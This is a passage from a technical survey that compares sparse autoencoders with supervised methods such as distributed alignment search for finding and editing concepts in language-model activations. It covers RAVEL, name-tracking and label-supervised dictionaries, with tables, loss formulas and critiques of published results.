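The first test replaced the heads' activations with reconstructions and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name survived. The reverse test removed the reconstruction and kept only the average and the error. SAEs trained on the task did well on both tests, though not as well as the supervised dictionary. SAEs trained on web text did notably worse. Most of the task SAEs recovered over 80% of the preference, but they could use up to 25 latents, while the supervised dictionary uses three vectors.

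To test control, an algorithm chose up to $k$ latents to remove or add to bring the edited activation as close as possible to the ideal one. With $k=2$, it could swap one latent for another, just as a supervised edit swaps one vector for another. Task SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty did markedly worse than the supervised dictionary. Top-k SAEs were competitive with it, as were gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. With SAEs trained on web text, edits often had to change 32 or more latents to have a noticeable effect, and some of these edits replaced nearly everything the SAE had reconstructed.

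A control experiment supports this result. Task SAEs with decoder directions frozen at their random starting values did much worse than ordinary task SAEs, and about as well as the SAEs trained on web text. On RAVEL, by contrast, nearly random SAEs did as well as trained ones, probably because a RAVEL mask can swap any number of latents, while the edits here change only two to six.

The interpretability test looked for a simple description of when each latent is active, such as "the answer is Mary". Both kinds of SAE had many latents with accurate descriptions (an F1 above 0.8), so an accurate description is weak evidence of control. For example, one latent accurately matched a group of 23 names that included both Emma and Ethan, but swapping that latent can't turn Emma into Ethan.

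These results don't fully separate the effect of training data from that of architecture, because all the name-tracking SAEs trained on web text used ReLU and an L1 penalty, and between 20% and 90% of their latents were dead. The fairest comparison is with task SAEs of the same type, which still did better.

A smaller experiment suggests that a better architecture isn't enough. Makelov and colleagues trained top-k SAEs on the general training data of a 33-million-parameter story model, then tried to change which animal a child in the prompt loves without changing the child's favourite sport. Changing up to eight latents did not reproduce the full effect of a supervised edit. For the "greater-than" task in GPT-2 small, they trained the SAEs on task data, and swapping two latents gave the same prediction as the ideal edit 90% of the time, compared with 38% for no edit.

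### Strength matters as well as frequency

Training on task-specific data makes a variable more frequent, but its variance also depends on how strongly the model represents it. One attention head in layer 10 carries both the answer and the repeated name. Removing either has a similar effect on the output, though the vectors for the answer are slightly longer. Across many dictionary sizes and sparsity settings, Makelov and colleagues found latents for up to 85% of the possible answers but no more than 10% of the repeated names.

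They then subtracted part of the answer's vector from every activation and trained new SAEs. The more they subtracted, the more latents they found for the repeated name. This is direct evidence that one causally relevant variable can take latents away from another merely by having more variance, even when every training example contains both.

Training on task data doesn't prevent feature splitting either. SAEs often used ten or more latents for the order of the names, which has only two values. Makelov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data from two overlapping clusters in 100 dimensions. At every sparsity setting they tried, a dictionary of 1,000 partly random latents had a lower loss than the ideal dictionary of two latents, one per cluster. They estimated the loss for unlimited data, so more examples would not fix the problem.

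### Matching the supervised edits

The 2024 version of the paper had used only ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and had not tuned them much for editing. Makelov (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, then ran a more systematic search and found that top-k SAEs could almost match the supervised dictionary. (IOI, for indirect object identification, is the usual name for the name-tracking task.)

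Part of the improvement came from choosing the SAE for each head with a rule that takes little compute. For SAEs with a sparsity penalty, the rule was to pick, from four penalties and 14 training checkpoints, the combination whose edits came closest to the ideal activations. This selection therefore used counterfactual prompts, as DAS does, but only to choose among 56 trained dictionaries. The top-k SAEs needed less tuning, but they were set to three active latents because the task was known to involve three facts.

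### Why RAVEL gives a worse result

On RAVEL, none of the SAEs that Chaudhary and Geiger tested came close to DAS. SAEs trained on general text did badly on both RAVEL and name tracking. The good results on name tracking came from SAEs trained on that task, and the two tests also penalise different things.

In the name-tracking test, the source prompt differs from the base prompt only in the fact being edited. A dictionary with a separate latent for every combination of answer, repeated name and order would therefore give the right output every time. Replacing the latent for "Mary, John, Mary first" with the one for "Mike, John, Mike first" would work even though the dictionary doesn't separate the three attributes. RAVEL detects this merging because the source city usually differs from the base city in several attributes.

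Makelov and colleagues guard against merging by measuring how much of the reconstruction an edit removes. If $\hat a$ is the reconstruction without the decoder bias, a latent with activation value $z_i$ and direction $d_i$ has the weight

$$\frac{z_i\,d_i\cdot\hat a}{\lVert \hat a\rVert^2}.$$

The weights of all active latents add up to 1, so an edit that swaps a fully merged latent removes a weight of 1. This makes merging visible but doesn't lower the accuracy score.

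The way the studies choose latents also favours name tracking. Makelov and colleagues' algorithm uses the ideal activation for each pair of prompts and can pick different latents each time, whereas Chaudhary and Geiger's mask has to work for every pair of cities. However, their mask can swap any number of latents, which makes RAVEL more lenient in that respect.

The attributes themselves may matter most. With 216 names and two orders, the task has about 93,000 combinations, far too many for a dictionary of 1,024 latents to have one for each. The attributes are also independent, so merging them saves little. By contrast, a city's country determines its continent, and a dictionary can easily have a latent for every city.

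Huang and colleagues provide some evidence that suitable text alone doesn't overcome this. For each type of entity, they trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences that mentioned one of the entities. These SAEs still did worse than multi-task DAS. But Huang and colleagues chose latents with a classifier rather than a mask, so poor selection may partly explain the result.

### Dictionaries for one subject

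A task with fixed templates is unusually narrow. Collecting text about a subject, such as biology, is often more practical. Researchers commonly use this text to fine-tune a general SAE, to train a small SAE directly, or to train a small SAE on whatever the general one fails to reconstruct. The target for this last type, called a residual SAE, is $x-g(x)$, where $g(x)$ is the general SAE's reconstruction. The final reconstruction is the sum of both SAEs' outputs.

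A comparison at layer 12 of Gemma 2B used school and college textbooks, with 1 to 10 million tokens per subject. At the same L0, the fine-tuned and direct SAEs recovered slightly more of the loss caused by the general SAE than the residual SAE did. But fine-tuning left the latents and their encoders almost unchanged, so it improved the output without finding many new features. The residual SAE's latents activated less often on web text and were less like the general SAE's. Raters in a blind test also judged them more specific to the subject than the direct SAE's latents.

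When there is little text on a subject, researchers can search for more. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) started with 9,200 tokens of physics papers and retrieved 13.9 million similar tokens from OpenWebText to fine-tune a general SAE. At the same L0, the model's loss on physics text was lower than with an SAE fine-tuned on ordinary web text. Retrieving text by meaning worked better than matching keywords, especially on physics questions in a different format. The resulting latents also promoted more of the rare words in physics papers.

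Muhamed and colleagues tried giving rare concepts still more weight by changing how the loss averages over examples. If $L_i$ is the usual SAE loss on example $i$ of $N$, their tilted loss is

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\Bigl(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i e^{tL_i}\Bigr).$$

For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, the ordinary average is 2. The tilted loss is 2.43 at $t=1$ and 2.93 at $t=10$, so a larger $t$ makes training concentrate more on the worst example. With a large $t$, the latents covered more rare words and had more predictive explanations, while model loss stayed about the same for typical values of L0. Muhamed and colleagues describe the trade-off as better detection of rare concepts but less precise control.

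The best causal evidence for specialised SAEs comes from Marks and colleagues, who tested whether they could remove gender from a profession classifier. They used five biographies to retrieve 8 million tokens, fine-tuned the SAEs on them, and removed latents related to gender. Accuracy for the worst-off group, such as male nurses, rose from 76.0% with general SAEs to 88.5% with specialised ones. Overall accuracy rose only from 88.5% to 90.2%, and retraining the classifier after the removal almost eliminated the difference for the worst-off group (89.0% against 89.5%). The specialised SAEs also used more latents (908 against 602), so the comparison may not be at equal sparsity.

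### Training on differences between activations

Pairs of texts offer another way to remove unwanted variance, because whatever the two texts share cancels when one subtracts their activations. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, train a dictionary on the difference $\delta=\tilde x-x$ between two activations:

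$$\min_{r,\,q}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \delta-q(r(\delta))\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert r(\delta)\rVert_1\le\beta .$$

The encoder $r$ and decoder $q$ are linear maps plus a constant, and $\beta$ limits how much the latents may change on average. There is no ReLU, so a latent can be positive or negative, depending on the direction of the change. In one of Joshi and colleagues' examples, a description of "pretty pink round matte" glasses becomes "ugly grey round metallic". Only three concepts change. The shape and the object stay the same, so they cancel out.

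Joshi and colleagues prove that this objective recovers the true directions under several assumptions. The model must represent concepts linearly, and no more concepts may change across the dataset than the activation has dimensions. The changes must also be varied enough that, for each concept, every other concept changes in at least one pair where the first stays the same.

A city's country and continent don't meet this last condition. Moving from Paris to Berlin changes the country but not the continent. Moving to a city on another continent, however, also changes the country, except within the few countries that span two continents. The proof also works under a weaker condition, so the method might still separate country and continent. Nobody appears to have tried it on RAVEL.

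The main results are for the final layer of Gemma-2-2B. The score measures how closely each concept correlates with its paired latent, where 1 is a perfect match. The linear probe is a classifier trained on the concept labels.

| Pairs | Difference-trained | Gemma Scope SAE | Best SAE trained from scratch | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
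| Two concepts, changing together or separately | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Two correlated concepts, one changing per pair | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The advantage is large only for the two correlated concepts, where differences should help most. On real text, the improvement over SAEs is mostly small, and for biographies it is well within the variation between runs (a standard deviation of about 0.21). The probe performs much better on three of the four real datasets.

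Joshi and colleagues also tested steering, and their directions were closer than the SAEs' to the true change in activation on held-out pairs. Their English-to-French direction, learned from words for occupations, also transferred better to words for household objects. But both tests compare directions at the last layer, where little of the model's computation remains. In a small generation test, their gender direction produced female pronouns at a lower steering strength than Gemma Scope's did. Joshi and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary and don't claim that their method is better than SAEs in general.

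### Supervision hidden in the choice of data

Training an SAE on five biographies gives it very little information beyond their subject. Training it on a template with slots for names gives it much more, because almost nothing but the names varies. Whoever fills the slots also knows which name went where, so the prompts are already labeled. The supervised dictionary for name tracking needed only those labels and some averaging, so an SAE that matches it on the same prompts saves almost no work.

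When all pairs of activations differ in the same known concept, the average difference within pairs already gives that concept's direction, so no dictionary is needed. With two concepts and only one changing per pair, the dictionary has to sort the pairs into two groups, which is a modest achievement.

Joshi and colleagues point out that one could instead pair texts at random, which would need no such knowledge. But random pairs lose much of the benefit of subtraction. If two web pages each have 50 active features and share 10, their difference involves 80, more than either page alone. Across many such pairs, nearly every feature in the model will change at least once. If the superposition hypothesis is right, the number of changing features will then exceed the number of dimensions, and the proof no longer applies.

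Narrow data also limits what a dictionary can find. Anything that stays constant in the training text becomes part of the decoder bias, so an SAE trained only on European cities is unlikely to learn a latent for Europe. In contrastive training, anything that both texts in every pair share disappears, even if the model relies on it. An SAE can also fit the style of the text instead of the subject. When Muhamed and colleagues trained repeatedly on their physics seed text, the results improved on similar papers but got worse on physics questions in another format.

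## Adding labels or interventions to the training loss

Researchers already supply some supervision when they choose an SAE's training text. They can also add it directly to the loss, as concept labels for the text or as the answers a model should give after an intervention. This may well improve the latents for the supervised concepts. But DAS already finds subspaces for concepts that researchers can name, so a supervised dictionary is most worthwhile if its other latents improve too.

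### Where supervision enters

A plain SAE is trained without supervision. Researchers can choose its training text and use labels to select latents after training. *Steering LLMs?* selects latents with labelled datasets, and they steer much better than AxBench's did, though not as well as prompting. Adding a label term to the training loss provides more supervision by tying particular latents to particular concepts. DAS is the most supervised of these methods because it learns its features entirely from counterfactual outputs, which are the answers the model should give after each intervention.

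The RAVEL scores that Huang and colleagues reported for Llama2-7B roughly follow this order. The table gives each method's disentangle score, in percent, at its best layer.

| Method | What builds the features | What selects them | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full vector | – | – | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | Variance | Attribute labels | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | Reconstruction and sparsity | Attribute labels | 48.6 | 46.8 |
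| Adversarial probe | Attribute labels | – | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Neuron mask | – | Counterfactual outputs | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Multi-task neuron mask | – | Counterfactual outputs | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | Counterfactual outputs | – | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | Counterfactual outputs | – | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Huang and colleagues classify the SAE as unsupervised, but they used attribute labels to select its latents. The adversarial probe uses the same labels to build its features, by finding a subspace whose removal stops a linear classifier from predicting the attribute. The probe ties with the SAE on new entities and leads by four points on new prompts. Neither method clearly beats not intervening, which would score about 50. Counterfactual outputs help more than labels do, especially when they are used to build the features.

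Multi-task DAS also penalises changes to the other attributes. For a target $A$ among $n$ attributes, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{Cause}(A)+\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{A^*\neq A}\mathcal{L}_{Iso}(A^*),$$

where each term is the cross-entropy of the model's answer after the same swap. Cities have six attributes, so there are five Iso terms. The Iso terms added 8.3 points to DAS on new prompts, compared with 4.1 for neuron masks. They still could not separate latitude from longitude.

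### Reserved latents for labelled concepts

In *SCAR*, Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) proposed a sparse autoencoder conditioned on a labelled concept such as toxicity. The autoencoder can detect the concept and steer the model before it generates text. A later workshop paper, *Resilient Multi-Concept Steering in LLMs via Enhanced Sparse "Conditioned" Autoencoders*, extended this to several concepts.

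Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, give a more general version called G-SAE. It reserves one latent for each of $c$ concepts and keeps every latent's value $f_i$ between 0 and 1. If $y_i$ is 1 when concept $i$ is present and 0 otherwise, the loss is

$$\frac{\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\lVert x\rVert_2^2}-\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\bigl[y_i\log f_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-f_i)\bigr].$$

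On a toxic token, a toxicity latent adds 0.11 to the label term if its value is 0.9 and 1.61 if its value is 0.2, before averaging over concepts. The other latents have no labels and are used only for reconstruction.

Härle and colleagues used three labelled datasets: toxic and harmless text, Shakespeare with modern paraphrases, and text in which 24 kinds of private information are labelled word by word. In the first two, every token has the label of its passage. Their SAEs for Llama-3-8B have 24,576 latents, of which 2,048 are active per token, far more than in most SAEs. For comparison, they also trained ordinary SAEs on the same data without the label term.

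The best single G-SAE latent identified its concept with 86% accuracy on average, compared with 70% for the ordinary SAE, which needed 41 latents to match the G-SAE. The G-SAE loss trains latents to identify concepts, so steering is a more informative test. Each steering score below is the average of a rating for the concept and a rating for language quality.

| Method | Less toxic | Shakespearean | Both | More private |
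|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Difference vector | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary SAE | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| G-SAE | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

G-SAE beats the ordinary SAE on all four tasks, but on two of them it does little or no better than a difference vector made from at most 120 labelled samples. Härle and colleagues say G-SAE does well on toxicity because it adjusts the steering strength to how much of the concept is present. That can't be right, because the method fixes this adjustment at 1 when steering a single concept.

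### Reading a concept and writing it

G-SAE and difference vectors probably score alike because they find similar directions. The label term acts only on the encoder, where it amounts to training a logistic classifier for each concept. The decoder direction comes from reconstruction. Suppose a reserved latent predicts its label perfectly, so that $f$ is always 0 or 1, and let $r$ be whatever part of the activation the other latents fail to reconstruct. The decoder direction with the lowest squared error is then

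$$d=\mathbb{E}[r\mid f=1]-\mathbb{E}[r\mid f=0].$$

This direction is a difference in means, minus anything the other latents already cover. It doesn't depend on how the model uses the direction, because labels only describe the text. Guo and colleagues showed that existing latents can have a strong statistical link with a concept without strongly affecting the output.

The formula also points to a weakness of label losses. If the free latents also reconstruct the concept, $r$ contains little of it, so the reserved latent can detect the concept accurately but have little effect on it.

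### One latent for each kind of question

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, address this weakness directly. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on invented biographies of 1,000 people, froze it, and reserved one latent for each of six kinds of question, such as birth date, university and employer. Another 10,000 latents stayed free. After ordinary SAE training, they added three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{SAE}+\lambda_1\,\mathrm{CE}(z_c,y_{rel})+\lambda_2\lVert \mathrm{corr}(z_c,z_r)\rVert_F^2+\lambda_3\,\mathrm{CE}(V(z_c),y_{ans}).$$

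Here $z_c$ holds the reserved latents and $z_r$ the free ones. The first new term makes the correct reserved latent the strongest for each question. The second penalises correlations between reserved and free latents, and the third trains a small network $V$ to predict the answer from the reserved latents alone.

To test control, Yang and colleagues asked the model about one attribute and added the decoder direction for another. If the question is about a person's birth date and they amplify the university latent, the model should name that person's university. The answer must still be about the same person, so the test also measures isolation to some extent. The test changes which question the model answers, whereas RAVEL changes a fact about the entity.

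At layer 6, 84.7% of these swaps succeeded at the best strength (the paper's abstract gives 94.8%). At five times that strength, only 23% succeeded, and in 83% of the failures the answer was of the right kind but wrong for that person. On a harder task that chains two of 20 relations, swaps succeeded about four times as often as with an ordinary SAE. They also succeeded more often than swaps using a linear classifier's directions, even though the classifier identified the relation almost perfectly.

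The ablations fit the formula above. Without the correlation penalty, the right latent was still the strongest on 69% of questions in new wordings, but swap success fell to 4.6%. Success was similarly low, at 5.3%, without the label term. Without the answer term, success was still 72.0%, but only at 50 times the usual strength.

Yang and colleagues report that the answer term's cross-entropy is about 3.4 after training, which means the right answer typically gets a probability of about 3%. This doesn't support their claim that the term guarantees the reserved latents are sufficient to predict the answer. They acknowledge that the one-to-one match between latents and relations comes from the training and may not reflect the model's own structure.

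### A loss with interchange interventions

A dictionary could instead train directly on the effects of its swaps. Let $m_A$ be a mask over the latents assigned to attribute $A$, and let $f_b$ and $f_s$ be the latents on the base and source inputs. Swapping the masked latents, with the reconstruction error added back, gives

$$h'=h_b+W_{dec}\bigl(m_A\odot(f_s-f_b)\bigr).$$

The combined loss is then

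$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1+\gamma\,\mathrm{CE}\bigl(M(h'),\,y\bigr),$$

where $M(h')$ is the model's output after the swap. As in multi-task DAS, $y$ is the source's answer if the prompt asks about $A$ and the base's answer otherwise.

The reconstruction term makes the latents cover everything in the activation, including attributes nobody has labelled. The sparsity term keeps the number of active latents low. The interchange term penalizes the assigned latents if they fail to change $A$ or if they change anything else. With $\gamma=0$, the method is a local SAE. Without the reconstruction and sparsity terms, it is close to DAS, except that DAS reads and writes along the same directions, while an SAE has a separate encoder and decoder.

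The interchange term penalizes merging attributes, which the other objectives do not. In the earlier example, a single Paris latent had an L1 penalty of 1.73, compared with 3 for separate France, Europe and French latents, so merging lowers the loss by $1.27\lambda$. But swapping the merged latent for Tokyo's makes the continent wrong. If the correct answer, "Europe", then has a probability of 0.01, the cross-entropy is 4.6. With one such question per city token, separate latents have the lower loss once $\gamma$ exceeds about $0.28\lambda$. This weight is small, but the interchange term protects only the attributes in the training pairs.

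### The nearest published methods

No published sparse dictionary for a language model appears to have been trained with an interchange loss. Binary masks are trained with one, but they only select from existing latents. Yang and colleagues use swaps only for testing.

The closest sparse method, *TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026), is for time-series models. It changes a concept in a dictionary, decodes the result and runs the model on it. An extra loss term favours similar outputs when the same intervention is applied to different inputs, and different outputs for different interventions. The term doesn't specify the correct output, so it could be low for an intervention with a consistent but wrong effect. The dictionary also represents the model's input rather than its internal activations.

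*Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) trains on interchange interventions in a language model. The method learns an invertible map $f_\theta$, swaps a few coordinates of $f_\theta(h)$ and maps the result back. The map is invertible, so there is no reconstruction error. But the method isn't sparse and targets one chosen feature, so it is closer to DAS than to an SAE.

An interchange term may need less hand-made data than DAS normally uses. A counterfactual dataset supplies matched pairs of prompts and correct answers, and *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) varied the two separately. Matched pairs helped little on their own, because a larger pool of source prompts made up for losing them. When the model answered incorrectly, training towards its own output distribution found better subspaces than training towards the labelled answer. The resulting method used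 neither matched pairs nor labelled answers, and it performed about as well as DAS with the same data and training budget.

### One supervised search for many attributes

DAS normally needs a separate subspace for each attribute and a person to choose the token position. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, train one network, a hypernetwork, to handle both. It reads a description such as "the country of a city" together with the model's activations on the base and source prompts. It then chooses which tokens to swap and produces a vector $v$ that reflects a shared set of directions $R$ into a new set:

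$$R_A=R\left(I-\frac{2vv^{\top}}{v^{\top}v}\right).$$

A reflection preserves lengths and angles, so the new directions remain perpendicular. Each subspace has 128 of the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3-8B's residual stream.

The table gives disentangle scores on RAVEL in percent. The symmetric version has to treat base and source prompts alike when it chooses tokens.

| Method | Cities | Nobel laureates | Occupations | Objects | Verbs | Average |
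|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task DAS | 66.9 | 74.8 | 69.4 | 91.5 | 77.0 | 75.9 |
| HyperDAS, one per entity type | 82.4 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 95.0 | 96.0 | 84.7 |
| HyperDAS, one for all types | 74.7 | 69.8 | 78.9 | 93.7 | 91.4 | 81.7 |
| Symmetric, one per entity type | 83.9 | 73.8 | 68.1 | 96.2 | 62.6 | 76.9 |
| Symmetric, one for all types | 55.8 | 50.4 | 51.7 | 60.5 | 55.7 | 54.8 |

These averages are calculated from the scores for each type; Sun and colleagues report 80.7 for the single network, apparently by mistake. That network covers 23 attributes and still scores almost 6 points higher than multi-task DAS. On one attribute, training HyperDAS takes about 2.4 times as much computation per epoch as training multi-task DAS, but on all 23, HyperDAS needs less memory (68 GB against 110 GB).

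It is less clear that HyperDAS finds the model's own variables. If a variable is stored at some token, one should be able to both read and change it there. But for cities with three-token names, the standard version usually reads from the last token of the source's name and writes to the second-to-last token of the base's. The symmetric version avoids this mismatch and does slightly better on cities, but much worse on verbs. When one symmetric network covers all entity types, it performs barely better than no intervention.

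The hypernetwork also learned a shortcut. When its input showed that a prompt asked about country but the target was latitude, it learned not to intervene at all, which gave a perfect Iso result without isolating anything. Sun and colleagues now hide the part of the prompt that names the attribute. They also penalise swaps that blend many tokens, because without a suitable penalty the network scored about 94% in training but failed when each token could be paired with only one other. A dictionary trained on an interchange loss might learn similar shortcuts, though it would have fewer opportunities if it received only one activation at a time.

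### Attributes without labels

Härle and colleagues' SAEBench results give a rough idea of whether labels help the rest of the dictionary. The disentanglement metric, presumably RAVEL, covers facts that had no labels in training. (The privacy labels mark which words are cities, but not which country a city is in.)

| Labelled concept | Loss recovered: ordinary SAE | Loss recovered: G-SAE | Disentanglement: ordinary SAE | Disentanglement: G-SAE |
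|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.796 | 0.788 |
| Shakespearean style | 0.604 | 0.692 | 0.341 | 0.459 |
| Private information | 0.572 | 0.688 | 0.677 | 0.685 |

Two of the three changes in disentanglement are less than a point. The third, for Shakespearean style, is larger, but both SAEs score below 0.5 there, which is worse than no intervention. G-SAE also recovers more of the model's loss on this attribute, so it may have improved only because it damages the model less. These results are not good evidence that labels help separate unlabelled attributes.

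Labels may also make the rest of the dictionary worse. When Härle and colleagues fine-tuned a finished SAE with the 24 privacy labels, loss recovered fell from 0.991 to 0.897, so the share not recovered rose from about 1% to 10%. With a single label for toxicity or style, that share rose to only about 2%. They describe general performance as comparable, which is too generous for the privacy result. But they did not fine-tune on the same text without labels, so the narrow text could have caused the drop.

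The correlation penalty in AlignSAE could do more direct harm if researchers used it for facts like those in RAVEL. Suppose 10% of cities are French and 40% are European. Perfect latents for France and Europe then have a correlation of 0.41. If the France latent is reserved and the Europe latent is free, the loss penalises the Europe latent for being accurate. An Iso term avoids this problem because it measures whether changing one attribute changes the other, not whether they occur together.

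### Features planted by supervision

Supervision can also create a feature that controls the output but that the model doesn't use. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first records an attribute but has no effect on later layers, while the second determines the answer. If DAS learns the direction $u=(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and the source and base differ by $(2,0)$, the swap adds $uu^{\top}(2,0)=(1,1)$ to the base. This changes the second coordinate, and therefore the answer, even though the source and base differ only in the first. An SAE latent can do the same more easily, because its encoder can read from the first coordinate while its decoder writes to the second.

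Three controls would help detect planted features or show that the benefit is limited to labelled concepts.

| Control | Result that would count against the method | Who has run it |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out attributes | Only labelled attributes improve | Härle and colleagues, in part |
| Random labels | Training succeeds on scrambled answers | No one found, for training |
| Untrained model | The method works on a model that has learned nothing | Geiger and colleagues, for DAS |

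To test held-out attributes, one would train the dictionary on one attribute, such as a city's country, and then learn a mask for another, such as the city's language, without changing the dictionary. RAVEL's standard splits hold out entities or prompts but not attributes. HyperDAS takes a written description of the attribute, so one could give it an attribute it wasn't trained on, but Sun and colleagues tested only attributes from its training data.

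A random-label control could train the model to answer "Brazil" whenever the source city is Japanese, and scramble every other country in the same way. This should be hard to achieve with DAS, because it copies the source's own country information into the base. A supervised dictionary could learn the scrambled mapping with a latent that detects Japan and writes Brazil, and only the reconstruction term would discourage this. The control is therefore more important for hybrids than for DAS. Härle and colleagues shuffled labels only to find the chance level of their monosemanticity score, not to train an SAE.

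The untrained-model control exposed a problem with DAS, which scored above chance on very wide networks with random weights. No one seems to have run this control on a dictionary trained with labels. The nearest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who trained AlignSAE on successive checkpoints of a model learning the two-relation task. Early on, the right latent was the strongest only 38.4% of the time, which suggests that the label loss can't impose arbitrary structure. But the rate peaked well before the model could answer new questions. Yang and colleagues interpret the delay as the model organising the concepts before it learns to use them. If so, a reserved latent can match its label perfectly while the model still makes little use of the concept.

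## Whether an unsupervised objective could match supervised search in principle

None of the unsupervised dictionaries described so far reliably matches DAS. Perhaps researchers haven't found the right objective yet, or perhaps no unsupervised objective can do it. A dictionary can match DAS only if it can express the subspace that DAS finds, the training loss favours that dictionary over others, and researchers can pick out the right latents. The training loss is the main obstacle.

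### Expressing the subspace

Chaudhary and Geiger argue that an SAE could in principle do as well as DAS. DAS scores about 95% in the early layers of GPT-2 small using only linear subspaces, and an SAE's latents could span the same subspaces.

Such a dictionary is easy to write down. For each direction $u$ in the subspace, include one latent whose encoder and decoder both point along $u$, and another whose encoder and decoder both point along $-u$. With ReLU and no biases, the pair returns

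$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u\cdot x)\,u+\mathrm{ReLU}(-u\cdot x)\,(-u)=(u\cdot x)\,u ,$$

which is exactly the part of the activation along $u$. Swapping these pairs for every direction in the subspace therefore has the same effect as the DAS swap. With 1,536 latents, the dictionary covers all 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small without any reconstruction error.

This dictionary isn't sparse, however, because one latent of each pair is nearly always active, which makes L0 about 768. The country subspace that DAS found at layer 1 takes up 76% of the dimensions and would need about 584 active latents by itself. A sparse dictionary has to give each country its own latent instead, with only one active at a time.

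### From spanning to swapping

A dictionary can span the right subspace and still fail to isolate an attribute. Suppose country varies along $(1,0)$ and continent along $(0,1)$, and the dictionary's latents point along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. These latents span the whole plane, but a mask can only include or exclude a whole latent, and swapping either one generally changes the continent as well as the country.

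To match DAS, some set $A$ of latents has to satisfy

$$\sum_{i\in A}\bigl(f_i(h_s)-f_i(h_b)\bigr)\,d_i\;\approx\;UU^{\top}(h_s-h_b)$$

for every base activation $h_b$ and source activation $h_s$. The left side is the change from swapping the latents, and the right side is the change from the DAS swap.

If each country has its own latent, $A$ has to contain all the country latents. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) shows why, using the example of one latent for "the previous token is John" and another for "the previous token is Mary". To change John to Mary, both latents have to be swapped. Swapping only the Mary latent produces an activation that represents both names, while swapping only the John latent removes John without adding Mary. A mask trained on 150 countries could also miss the latents for 50 others.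 A DAS subspace can handle new countries more easily if the model represents all countries in the same few dimensions.

The encoder's nonlinearity can also discard information that a swap should transfer. In a top-k SAE, a Japan latent with a value of 2 is set to zero if at least k other latents have higher values on the source input. Swapping the country latents then removes France without adding Japan. DAS reads its coordinates linearly, so activity outside the subspace cannot set them to zero.

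### One latent per city

A dictionary can score perfectly on the usual losses and still be useless for isolating attributes. Suppose that each city $c$ always produces the same activation vector $x_c$, and that no two cities' vectors point in the same direction. Suppose also that the dictionary has one latent per city, with encoder and decoder directions both equal to $d_c = x_c/\lVert x_c\rVert$, and keeps only the largest latent on each token.

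On Paris, the Paris latent has the value $\lVert x_{Paris}\rVert$. Any other city's latent has this value multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two cities' vectors, which is less than 1. The Paris latent therefore always has the largest value, and its output is exactly $x_{Paris}$. The squared error is zero, L0 is 1, and the output KL is zero. Errors at later layers are also zero, so the downstream loss doesn't penalize this solution. A transcoder can do the same by setting each city's decoder vector to the MLP's output for that city.

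Swapping both the Paris and Tokyo latents replaces the whole vector, and swapping neither leaves it unchanged, so either choice gets a disentangle score of 0.5 on this pair. Swapping only one leaves the activation with both cities or neither, and there is no reason to expect this to isolate the country.

This is an extreme case. Real activations vary with context, and a dictionary has to represent much more than cities. Limited capacity can force it to share latents when there are too many combinations to store separately, as in the name-tracking task. But a city's country almost always determines its continent, so there are only about 200 combinations to store. A latent for each combination can represent everything that 200 country latents and six continent latents can, with one fewer latent active per token. A penalty on description length doesn't favour separating country from continent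 either, because the continent adds practically no information once the country is known.

### Combinations that text never contains

All these losses average over activations that real text produces. On those activations, a merged dictionary and a separated one can have identical reconstructions, so any loss that depends only on the reconstruction is the same for both. An interchange intervention can make a model represent a city as being in both Japan and Europe. No text about real cities contains that combination, and none of the losses has a term for it.

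The same limit applies to formal guarantees about the output. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derive an upper bound on a language model's expected loss from a version of the model that runs on SAE reconstructions:

$$R(M)\le R(h_G)+\epsilon_{loss}+\Delta\,\eta .$$

$R(h_G)$ is the loss using only latents from a fixed pool $G$, $\epsilon_{loss}$ is the average change in loss from inserting the SAE, $\eta$ is the chance that a new text needs latents outside the pool, and $\Delta$ is the range of possible losses. The bound is informative for GPT-2 small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. But the city dictionary would do perfectly on the middle term and could have $\eta=0$, because the bound doesn't concern individual latents. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal explicitly leave the causal interpretation of latents out of scope.

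The proof by Guo and colleagues that observation can't determine the effect of an edit relies on the same gap. Let $F(x)$ be the model's response to an activation, and choose a direction $\zeta$ perpendicular to every difference between observed activations. The response

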